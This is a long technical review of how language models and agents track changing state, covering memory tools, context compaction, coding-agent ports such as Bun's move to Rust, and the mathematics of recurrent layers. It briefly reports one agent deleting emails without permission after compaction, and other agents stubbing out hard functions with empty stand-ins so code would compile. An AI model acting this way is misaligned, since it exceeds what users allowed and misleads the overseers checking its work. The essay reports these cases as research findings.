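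Products still have this problem. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice, in which it had to think of a five-digit number and score guesses. It contradicted itself in every game, by the seventh turn at the latest. In one game, its first six answers left only one possible number, but when the researchers' system guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. The researchers propose having a program outside the model choose the number and score the guesses.

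Some newer interfaces keep reasoning between turns, so a secret the model writes down there can remain available. The model still has to use it, and Gemini 3's thinking mode failed to do so when the user guessed its chosen number.

### Is written reasoning a wasteful workaround?

Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning "an inefficient workaround for a structural deficiency" and a "cop out" for conclusions that people reach automatically, such as which kind of bank Fred drove to. Each written step requires a full pass through the model, even if the update needs only a simple lookup. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can also convey at most about 17 bits, whereas the vectors inside the model contain thousands of numbers.

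*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) gives some evidence that models can avoid some of the context growth caused by writing out intermediate results. Its method updates a hidden state while the model reads. On simple state-tracking tasks, it worked better than written reasoning on sequences longer than those in training.

Writing out intermediate steps already works on many hard problems and can, in theory, handle any sequence of updates to a finite state. Models also need far fewer training examples to learn to track a state this way than to learn to do it in one pass. Results from He and colleagues show that on the hardest tasks, no fixed number of extra passes can replace a growing chain of steps, whether those passes produce tokens or hidden vectors, so some of the sequential work is unavoidable. A more efficient design would therefore have to do this work with less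 computation, for example by updating a state at every token as it reads.

For a small state, such as the order of five objects, written reasoning seems sufficient if the model is accurate enough and has room to write. It is less suitable when the state is large or the model cannot predict what it will need later. A model reading a novel may need any of hundreds of relationships between characters, and it cannot restate them all after every scene.

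## What does editable memory outside the model add?

Written reasoning becomes impractical when the state is large, but an ordinary program can hold hundreds of variables and overwrite any of them immediately. Many current systems therefore let the model use such a program. The model writes a command as ordinary tokens, the surrounding software runs it, and the output is added to the context as text. The context still only grows, while the overwriting happens in external state, such as a file, a database or the memory of a running Python session.

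Writing and running code can replace thousands of reasoning steps. If a document lists 1,000 swaps in a regular format, the model can write a short script that applies them all and prints the result. In Lee's rerun of StateBench, the GPT-6 models used this method to solve most of the problems they had failed by reasoning alone. The method is less direct when the updates come in ordinary prose, because the model has to interpret each one and decide what to store.

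### Copies that go out of date

A tool returns a copy, which stays the same when the original changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop, where a configuration file sets the order total that qualifies for free shipping. The first three rows of this table follow that example, and the last row adds a second read.

| What happens | Value in the file | Values in the context |
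|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the file | 100 | 100 |
| Someone else lowers the threshold | 50 | 100 |
| The agent says that an order of 60 does not ship free | 50 | 100 |
| The agent reads the file again | 50 | 100 and 50 |

After the second read, the model has to pick the later of two values, which current models do well. The software could also replace the old copy, so that only 50 remains in the context.

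If the agent lowered the threshold itself, its command is in the context, so the context still determines the current value. If a person or another program lowered it, the context doesn't contain the change, and no amount of reasoning can recover it. A recurrent model would have the same problem, so this failure is not specific to transformers.

Liu and colleagues used 40 question-answering tasks to test what helps. The software put a false detail into a file, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original text. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

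| Treatment of the old copy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software leaves it alone | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The software also warns that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent must view the changes before it answers | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The software replaces or removes the copy | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models also got 40 right when the files never changed. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread a file after the warning, and in 6 of 22 when it did not. The model could use the new value, but it often didn't reread the file to get it.

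The test gives little evidence of how often stale copies cause trouble in practice, because the researchers planted a false detail in every task and gave the agents no shell to check it with. The repair detects only edits made through one particular tool, and it does not correct summaries or plans that the model wrote from the old copy. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) point out in *Transfiver* that correcting the memory a user can see may have no effect if the model still works from another version.

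Replacing a copy also takes computation, because every cache entry after the changed text depends on that text. Some developers use simpler safeguards. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that records when it read each file and rejects an edit if the file has changed since then. The blog post *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* proposes adding the current contents of selected files to every request, so that old versions never build up in the history.

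Notes also go out of date. Coding agents start by reading an instruction file that describes a project's conventions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when the file specified one way of logging messages and all the existing code used another, agents followed the file. Adding one sentence led them to follow the code in nine out of ten choices across 40 projects.

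### Variables and documents the model can edit

A running program is a natural place to keep values that change often. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a Python session that stays open between turns. The model's context includes the names and types of the variables, but their contents appear there only when the model prints them, so a large table can stay in the session and take up almost no context.

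On simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, six models did 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points better with CaveAgent than with standard tool calls. The gains on airline tasks were smaller and partly within the noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistent variables, because CaveAgent also let models write loops and conditions, while standard tool calls do one thing at a time. Ran and colleagues also inspected the variables themselves after 40-turn scenarios. The four models they tested were right 81% to 100% of the time, but they didn't test a text-only version for comparison.

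*Canvas-of-Thought* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model keep its working state in a web page. The model can insert, modify, replace or delete any element of the page, such as a point in a geometric figure, by referring to its identifier. If a point is in the wrong place, the model changes its coordinates instead of writing a correction later in its text. A browser turns the page into an image, and a second model, the critic, compares that image with the original problem and lists the differences. The table shows scores on RBench-V, a test of visual reasoning in mathematics, physics, counting and games.

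| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, one attempt | 17.4 | 30.0 |
| Writing programs | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| Editable page, no critic | 26.9 | 30.8 |
| Editable page with critic | 32.4 | 31.5 |

GPT-5 improved greatly, but its starting score was suspiciously low, since the smaller GPT-5-mini got 25.2 with plain written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved with the page and did slightly better by writing programs. The methods in the last three rows also allowed up to six rounds, so some of GPT-5's gain may come from the extra attempts. GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per problem with the page, compared with 2,800 when writing programs.

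### Tools for models with a fixed-size memory

External memory matters more for state-space models, which are recurrent models such as Mamba that carry a fixed amount of information from token to token. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) proves that any such model eventually fails on tasks whose answers keep getting longer.

Once the model has read the input, its answer depends only on its state and on chance. A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ values, so the model can reliably give at most $2^b$ different answers. The sum of two 1,000-digit numbers takes about 3,300 bits, so a smaller state cannot distinguish all the possible sums. Written reasoning doesn't help, because the model computes that reasoning from the same state. A single tool call before the answer doesn't help either, because the result has to fit into that state too.

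Repeated tool calls remove the limit. Malach and colleagues give the model a memory with a pointer that it can move left or right to read and write one cell at a time. The model can then carry out the steps of a Turing machine, using the outside memory as the tape. A Turing machine has a finite list of rules, so once the training examples cover them all, the model needs no new rules for longer problems. The proof uses a learner that matches strings against its training examples, which is much simpler than how real networks learn.

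Experiments with real networks gave similar results on some tasks. Mamba learned addition from tool-use examples with numbers of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while two transformers trained the same way failed on longer numbers. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, the best of ten Mamba runs trained on up to eight disks solved 49% of twelve-disk puzzles.

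The outside memory in these experiments did not need to be editable, because the pointers read the original problem and the model's own earlier output, neither of which changed. The pointers helped by letting the model fetch each digit when it needed it instead of remembering all of them.

Another experiment did involve overwriting. Models trained on repairing small artificial programs, with up to 16 files, by passing a missing variable through a chain of files. A transformer imitating a real coding agent solved over 90% of the small programs, more than Mamba did. Mamba did much better on larger programs, provided that it had trained on examples of running the code, editing a few files and running it again. It failed on large programs when the examples instead involved printing every file and writing all the edits at once. The large programs also exceeded the 8,192 tokens of context that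 both models had trained on, so the transformer's decline may have more to do with unfamiliar lengths than with tracking changes.

### Replacing the past with a summary

Agents that work for hours run out of context. *REMORY* (2026) notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI offer a command for compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. The context then grows again until the next compaction.

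Deleting old material can work as well as summarizing it. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Complexity Trap*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects. One method summarized older turns, and the other replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and commands. Both roughly halved the cost in most cases. Solve rates usually changed little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fell from 40.4% with neither method to 36.4% with placeholders and 31.4% with summaries.

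A summary can also omit information that still applies. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the 30 sessions to 13, so the omission was not the only cause.

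In a broader test, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions, while a separate list kept more than 90%. Many of the long conversations in that test were unrelated pieces joined together, which may make one instruction easier to overlook. However, no method that Wang and colleagues tested kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in software projects.

The damage may be smaller in actual use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding chats and found that half of the instructions dropped by summaries never came up again. Agents broke 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of 137 that the summaries had kept, but that difference could easily be chance.

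Notes that a model rewrites have a similar weakness. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested questions about facts that change during a series of conversations, such as where someone lives. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the conversations in its context, but 77% when it had only a 300-character note that it rewrote after each conversation. In most failures, the model had left the fact out of the note or had not updated it. For example, it replied that it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved.

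GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the number of conversations rose from two to 48. Its note was limited to 300 characters, or about 50 words, but accuracy stayed at 28% with a note 24 times as long. This test had only 25 questions. Training a small model to keep facts current raised its score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78, which suggests that models can learn what to write.

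### Editing the past or keeping all of it

These losses raise the question of whether a model should overwrite its notes at all. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their own notes with agents that could search a complete log, which the software added to after every action. GPT-5.5 played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

| What the agent could use | Score |
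|---|---|
| Its own notes, which the software erased after every call | 19.9% |
| Its own notes | 24.0% |
| Complete log, with a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| Complete log, with reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Complete log, with reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Complete log, with all of these and tools for writing notes | 41.2% |

The log and Python were useful only in combination. An agent with Python and its own notes scored 24.0%, about the same as an agent that could read the log but had no other way to use it. Erasing the best agent's notes after every call lowered its score by only half a point. One agent (running on a different model) wrote a script that replayed every logged action through its own simulation of the game and checked whether the predicted boards matched the real ones. The log is never overwritten, much like a transformer's cache, but a program that reads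 it can compute the current state in variables that it does overwrite.

*MoM* (2026) found a similar advantage in keeping old facts. Mem0, a memory system in which a model adds, updates and deletes entries, correctly answered 30% to 45% of simple questions about changed facts. A system that stored every fact as given, with a tag for its order, correctly answered 90% to 94%. Deleting old values also makes mistakes permanent. When a later message withdrew a wrong update without repeating the original value, a system that kept old values recovered the original every time, while one that deleted them never did.

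If a memory system keeps old versions, a search may return the wrong one. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems with a policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both versions, always ranked the old one higher, and led agents to an unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

A system can avoid some of these problems by keeping the history but showing the model a short current state. In *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model can add, update and remove entries while it handles a request. When the request ends, the software stores those entries permanently and shows the model only an index of them. Suppose a user books hotel A for $200, and hotel B later drops to $160. Cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. The right decision depends on a cancellation rule from much earlier, which the model can look up through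 a link from its entry about the booking.

FlowState averaged a 25.9% success rate on a set of long tasks using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 21.3% when the same model kept the full history. It also raised the pass rate on customer-service tasks by 14 points and used at least 40% fewer tokens. Five other memory systems averaged between 15% and 22% on the long tasks, so most did no better than keeping the full history.

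### Should software keep the state?

*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the model only suggest changes to its memory, while ordinary software checks and applies them and can undo them. The software can reject invalid changes and will not omit a valid change that it receives. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) found that without such checks, an agent's mistaken summaries became part of its memory and distorted its later decisions.

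Software can also track an agent's progress. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of 36 search tasks when the software filtered out duplicates and recorded which result pages the agent had visited. When the software also kept a list of documents the agent had found but not yet submitted, success rose to 72.2%. In a robotics experiment in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), removing the step that updates stored positions lowered the score by 50 points on a task in which objects swap places, but hardly affected the other tasks.

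The opposing argument is that a perfect store is useless if the model doesn't read the right part at the right time. GLM 5.2, for example, failed to reopen files after a warning. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that putting the whole memory into the context helped, but that selecting what mattered at the moment scored 2.8 points higher. Software can also decide when the model reads its memory. In the robotics experiment, leaving that decision to the agent lowered scores by 17.2 points on the ten tasks that relied on notes.

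Dividing the work between the model and software works best when the software can define the state in advance, as with room assignments or account balances. Lee's method therefore suits long lists of swaps better than project comments that don't state the new value, because a program cannot correctly apply an update that the model has misread.

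## Does the limit hold back long coding tasks?

Coding agents keep a project's state in files they can reread, and they can run the code to see what it does. A network that tracks changes poorly might therefore still write good software. The most direct evidence of how well the network itself tracks state comes from tests in which a model predicts a program's result without running it. Large software projects provide further evidence, but it is harder to interpret.

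### Predicting what a program does

Meta trained its Code World Model (CWM), an open transformer, on traces, which are records of running programs. Each trace alternates between a command and the values of the variables after it runs. CWM predicts a program's output by writing out such a trace, a form of written reasoning that restates the full state at every step.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where CWM goes wrong. CWM predicted the right output for 85.0% of the 800 short Python functions in CruxEval and failed on the other 120. In six of these failures the trace exceeded the model's 32,000-token limit, and in another 17 the model made a mistake with a loop or a counter. These 23 cases, about a fifth of the failures, most resemble losing track during a long run.

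Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs, splitting each nested expression into several lines with named intermediate results. Accuracy rose to 90.4%, or about 43 more correct answers. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone, because only the failed programs got one.

A harder test used permutation composition. Each program had five variables and 8 to 128 commands, and each command rearranged all five variables. GPT-5 had to reply with only the final values, and its accuracy fell quickly as the programs grew longer. CWM wrote full traces but got none of the programs with 64 or more commands right.

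The traces unexpectedly showed that CWM often updated the variables correctly but copied the wrong command from the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands and had the model write only the values, its accuracy was about 90% even at 128 commands. Comparing this result with GPT-5's gives CWM an advantage, since GPT-5 got no such help.

Copying the next command is a problem of recall, because the program does not change while the model traces it. The model has to find its place, and repeated commands may make that difficult. Five variables can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a random list of 64 commands contains about 17 identical pairs. A model that finds its place by searching for the command it has just written could find the wrong copy and continue from there.

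Rahmani describes the test behind the 90% result in two ways, and they lead to different conclusions about state tracking. According to one passage, the model received only the correct commands, which would mean it made about one error per 1,000 updates. According to another, it also received the correct values after each command, so errors could not carry over. In that case, the test measured only single updates and could not show that wrong commands caused most of the original failures.

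### Why strings were harder

CWM also had trouble with nested calls such as `upper(replace(strip(x)))`, where each function works on the result of the one inside it. Rahmani chose 15 string functions that the model handled well on their own, averaging 95.3% accuracy, and tested 100 combinations at each nesting depth. The last column shows the accuracy expected if errors at each function were independent.

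| Nested functions | Accuracy | With intermediate results on separate lines | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 63% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 43% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 28% | 79% |

When the functions worked on numbers, lists, sets, dictionaries or single characters instead, the model was right every time at depth five, so the number of steps was not the problem. Making the intermediate results visible hardly helped.

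Rahmani attributes the difficulty to tokenization. A comma may be its own token in one place and part of a longer token in another, so a model that has to split a string at its last comma may not find a matching token. Strings are common in real programs, but this weakness concerns how a model represents text, so a network that could overwrite its memory would have it too.

### How much tracking real functions need

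CWM got 85% of the CruxEval functions right, even though many of them have high sensitivity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* defines sensitivity as the number of steps at which changing a variable could alter the output. It counts those steps along the path that each function takes for its given input, with loops unrolled into a straight list.

In the paper's own synthetic problems, the r-trivial and aperiodic levels had low sensitivity and the two harder levels had high sensitivity. High sensitivity makes problems harder, though it does not prove that a function needs the hardest kind of tracking. At the general finite level, even models that had learned the task did worse on the more sensitive problems. Training on problems in order of increasing sensitivity made almost no difference for most architectures.

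These results suggest that a transformer can compute sensitive functions if it writes out each step, at least when the functions are as short as those in CruxEval. The results are weaker evidence about whole projects, because the four levels assume a fixed, finite set of states, whereas a codebase can keep gaining variables and files. The researchers leave that extension to future work, and they leave open how much cyclic state tracking explains the differences between architectures in practice.

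### The prediction that agents cannot change existing systems

In *Agents Cannot Maintain Systems* (May 2026), Jh Evans makes a stronger version of the argument that Zed's Conrad Irwin made the year before. Evans separates additive work, such as reading a codebase, mapping it and planning a change, from transformative work, which alters how an existing system behaves. Transformative work requires knowing which parts depend on each other and how a change will spread. Evans argues that language models fail at it because they "cannot maintain a stable internal representation of a system".

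One point in the essay resembles the formal problem of state tracking. Once a program has stored data, cached values or long-lived objects, the effect of a change depends on how the system reached its current state, so a programmer has to reason about that history. Evans concludes that agents can produce a complete change only in controlled demonstrations on code "tens of lines long", not in repositories that dozens of people have edited over years.

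Evans offers little support for this claim. He draws on work that AI companies published in 2023 and 2024, reports no test of a current agent, and invites readers to try one on their own repository. Several companies were already trying agents on repositories at a much larger scale.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

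Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours discussing how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote their decisions into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table, because Rust requires that information and Zig leaves it to the programmer. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections.

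None of the resulting code worked yet. After the agents had untangled circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the software saved to a file and divided among 64 agents. Agents then fixed failing tests in the same way, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole test suite had passed on every platform. The suite ran about 1.4 million checks on Linux alone.

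One engineer, Sumner, supervised this, mostly by reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

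The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, but Rust leaves out the code inside `debug_assert!` in release builds, so a check that also updated a list stopped updating it.

One regression looks more like losing track of the project. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right value. Nobody acted on the comment, though it was still in the file, so Bun could hold 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million.

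Other evidence confirms that the result works outside Anthropic's tests. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun.

### GitHub's port and a smaller one

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite would not have been affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that it ran to more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

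The engineers replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the port. A bridge between the two languages let old and new parts work together. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) and combined automated tests with human review. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of new code each.

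Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. According to Engineer's Codex, Toub led most of the work but had a team supporting him, and he spent about three weeks of his own time in addition to the tokens.

Anthropic describes a third migration, in which Mike Krieger moved a Python codebase to TypeScript. The table compares the three.

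| Project | Size | Time | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | One engineer monitored up to 64 agents at a time; other agents reviewed the code |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | About 14.5 weeks | One engineer led, with a team; people reviewed the changes |
| Anthropic's Python codebase | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | One weekend | Hundreds of agents passed eight checkpoints, three rounds of review and a final comparison with the original |

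### Translating a system and changing it

These projects contradict Evans's claim that agents can handle only tiny programs. They are weaker evidence against the claim about transformative work, because a port is supposed to preserve the system's behavior. Engineer's Codex notes that rewriting suits agents because they can check their work against the old program, which serves as a specification. A new feature has no old version to compare with, and people often discover what they want only by trying it.

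Bun's agents had an unusually good reference. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Many older systems have few tests, and much of their behavior is undocumented. According to Engineer's Codex, this undocumented behavior is what agents miss.

The ports still included some structural changes to a running system. Bun's agents divided one large unit of code into about 100 smaller ones, and GitHub's engineers changed the product while customers were using it. After the port, Sumner's team set up tests that feed random input to Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. When a test finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. By July this had produced about 15 proposed fixes, which are small but alter an existing system in the way Evans had ruled out.

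### Where agents still fall short

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65%. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026) tested six newer or similar models, and none met the employee standard on any task.

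Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

These are mostly failures of judgment. A model that keeps a mediocre first attempt may have tracked its contents correctly but misjudged its quality. The tasks also cover much more than programming, so the results show that agents remain limited on long professional work, but not that state tracking is the cause.

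Benchmarks in which an agent keeps changing the same codebase come closer to the question. One of these, EvoClaw, gives agents a continuous series of tasks instead of separate ones. According to results quoted in *When the Agent Becomes the Software*, scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in the continuous setting. The essay lists four reasons:

- **Context drift.** The codebase outgrows the model's context, and the agent loses sight of rules that apply to the whole system.
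- **Error propagation.** A small mistake in an early change causes more mistakes in later ones.
- **Technical debt.** The agent solves the current task in a way that makes future changes harder.
- **Weak verification.** The code passes its tests but contains a subtle mistake.

Only context drift concerns keeping track of the project's current state, and its proposed cause is the length of the material. Error propagation alone could produce a large drop, as it does on long chains of updates. An agent that gets 80% of single changes right would get all four changes in a dependent series right in only 41% of runs, even with perfect knowledge of the current code.

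### Changing how agents share a project

In *State, Not Tokens*, the independent researcher Palmer kept the model, tools and checks the same and varied only how the agents stored and passed on their work. The agents converted parts of jsdom, a JavaScript library that imitates a web browser, to TypeScript, which requires the types of data in different files to agree. A conversion counted as successful only if the strictest type check found no errors, the original tests passed and the agents had not used any of the language's ways to switch the check off.

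In one arrangement, a single agent converted everything. In another, many agents converted the files in dependency order, and each could read the files already converted. In the last, each agent converted one file from an untouched copy of the project, with a tool for searching the code, and the software merged the results at the end.

| Files to convert | One agent | Many agents, shared results | Many agents, separate copies |
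|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Successful | Successful | Failed |
| 120 | No type errors on one selection of files, some on another | No type errors on either selection | About 290 type errors |
| 364 | 16 type errors | 5 type errors, none after repairs | Not reported |

Agents with separate copies kept declaring the same names in conflicting ways because none of them could see what the others had decided. These conflicts grew from 10 cases on the smaller selections to 122 at 120 files. The cause was outside the network, since the agents never received the information they needed.

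Palmer expected the single agent to fail once the project no longer fit in its context, but it opened files as it needed them and converted up to 240 at once. At 364 files, it converted everything and passed the tests, but left 16 type errors, concentrated in the most difficult file. Palmer calls this a failure of capacity, but it could equally be a failure to solve one hard typing problem, since none of the evidence shows that the agent was wrong about what the code currently contained.

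The comparison at 364 files also favors the shared arrangement because only its agents got a round of repairs. Four more calls removed the last errors in about four minutes. Palmer argues that the single agent offered no natural place to restart, but someone could have opened a new session and asked the agent to fix the one file. Most sizes had only one to three runs, so the exact size at which an arrangement fails is uncertain.

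Another test interrupted the work on 24 files after 20 minutes. The shared arrangement had saved 17 finished files and later completed the rest, whereas the single agent had saved nothing usable. This advantage comes from saving work in stages, which would help an agent of any design.

### Why successes and failures are both ambiguous

When an agent in the Bun project fixed a compiler error, it could read the current file and make a change, and the next compiler run would show whether the error was gone. It never had to work out the file's contents from a history of edits. Because the project's state was on disk, as the previous section described, a successful rewrite shows that the whole system of agents, files and tests can follow a changing project, but not that the network can do so by itself.

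A failed run is equally hard to trace to the network. The agent may never have opened the relevant file, or may have relied on an old copy. It may have known the current code and still made a poor choice, or overlooked an instruction because its context had grown too long. Its training may have contained few examples of long projects. Some of these failures look the same from outside, because an agent that ignores a recent change and one that has lost track of it both write code that doesn't fit the current version.

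The studies so far separate only some of these causes. Palmer varied how agents store their work but used the same model throughout. In *When Context Changes*, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 solved every task when its prompt supplied the current state, so the obstacle on those tasks was working out the state. Neither study compared different kinds of network.

A decisive experiment would compare two models of the same size, with the same training, on the same coding tasks and with the same agent software. The only difference would be that one is an ordinary transformer and the other has some recurrent layers, which carry a state and update it.

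The researchers would vary the number of relevant changes while keeping the record the same length, for example by replacing edits to important files with equally long edits to unrelated ones. They would also run each task two ways. In one, the agents would have to rely on the record of edits, without rereading files or running tests. In the other, the software would show the model the current contents of the relevant files before each decision.

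| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the transformer gets worse as relevant changes increase, and current files remove the difference | The network's state tracking is the limit |
| Both models get worse as relevant changes increase, and current files help both | Both models track state poorly, perhaps because of their training |
| Both models get worse as the record grows, whatever the number of relevant changes | Length is the limit |
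| Both models fail even with the current files and a short record | Judgment, or too little training on such tasks |

Researchers could separate the two explanations in the last row by borrowing Rahmani's method of supplying the correct commands. They could give the agent the right decision at each step, such as which file to change and what the change should achieve, and leave it to write the code. This would show whether the agent had failed because it chose badly or because it could not write the code even when it knew what to do.

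The first result in the table would still leave open how much the limit matters in practice. Agents can normally reread files, so if current copies remove the difference, weak tracking mainly adds reading and testing. The effect could be large when tests take hours or when the agent cannot inspect the system it is changing. Olmo 3 and its hybrid version are nearly a suitable pair for the experiment, but models with seven billion parameters are probably too weak to work on a large codebase for hours.

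## Which recurrent layers can overwrite a state and still train in parallel?

A recurrent layer carries a fixed-size state from token to token and computes each new state from the old one and the new token. Tracking a changing state requires this same computation, so one recurrent layer can in principle follow changes through a text of any length. The LSTM that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested learned from as few as 47 examples to keep a running total.

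Older recurrent layers such as the LSTM are slow to train because each state depends on the previous one, so a computer has to process the training text one token at a time. A transformer processes all the tokens at once. Linear recurrent layers, whose update is linear in the old state, recover most of this speed. Some of them can replace a stored value or swap two values, while others, including the widely used Mamba, have about the same theoretical limits as a transformer on what they can track.

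### Why a linear update trains in parallel

A linear recurrent layer updates its state $S$ by the rule

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the token at position $t$ but not on the old state. Two updates in a row combine into one update of the same form:

$$S_2 = A_2(A_1 S_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,S_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

Suppose one token halves the state and adds 3, and the next doubles it and adds 1. Together they add 7, whatever the state was. A computer can therefore merge neighboring updates before it knows the state, then keep merging the results. 64,000 updates take sixteen rounds of merging, as with the shuffles of five objects.

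An LSTM passes the old state through a nonlinear function at every step. Combining two of these updates usually gives a more complicated function than either one, so the description of the merged update grows as more steps are combined.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how many steps must happen one after another on an ideal parallel machine. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a transformer needs 16 to 20 steps, up to a constant factor, and a linear recurrent layer needs about three times as many. A nonlinear recurrent layer needs 256 to 400, again up to a constant factor, unless a long-standing open problem about circuits has a surprising answer.

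Nonlinear layers can also train partly in parallel. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats the states at all positions as the unknowns in one large system of equations. It guesses all the states, approximates the nonlinear update as linear near that guess, solves the linear system in parallel, and repeats. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a dissertation, shows that for predictable systems the number of sequential steps grows with the square of the logarithm of the sequence length, not with the length itself. Roughly, a system is predictable if small errors in its state die out.

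### Erasing before writing

Many linear recurrent layers use their state as a memory for key-value pairs. The simplest is linear attention, which drops the softmax from ordinary attention so that a running sum can replace the cache. For a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, the update and the read are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Suppose a program sets x to 4 and later to 2, and the layer stores both values with the same unit vector $k$ as the key. The state is then $4k^\top + 2k^\top = 6k^\top$. Reading with $q = k$ gives $6k^\top k = 6$ instead of 2, because the layer added the new value to the old one.

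The delta rule, which the DeltaNet layer uses, first removes what the memory holds under the key. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined it with a gate that can fade the whole memory. Their Gated DeltaNet layer (GDN) uses the update

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(S_{t-1} - \beta_t u_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where $u_t = S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value that the memory returns under the key before the update, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. Subtracting $\beta_t u_t k_t^\top$ has the same effect as multiplying $S_{t-1}$ by the erasing matrix $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides of the update by $k_t$ shows what a later read under the same key returns:

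$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t (1 - \beta_t)\, S_{t-1} k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

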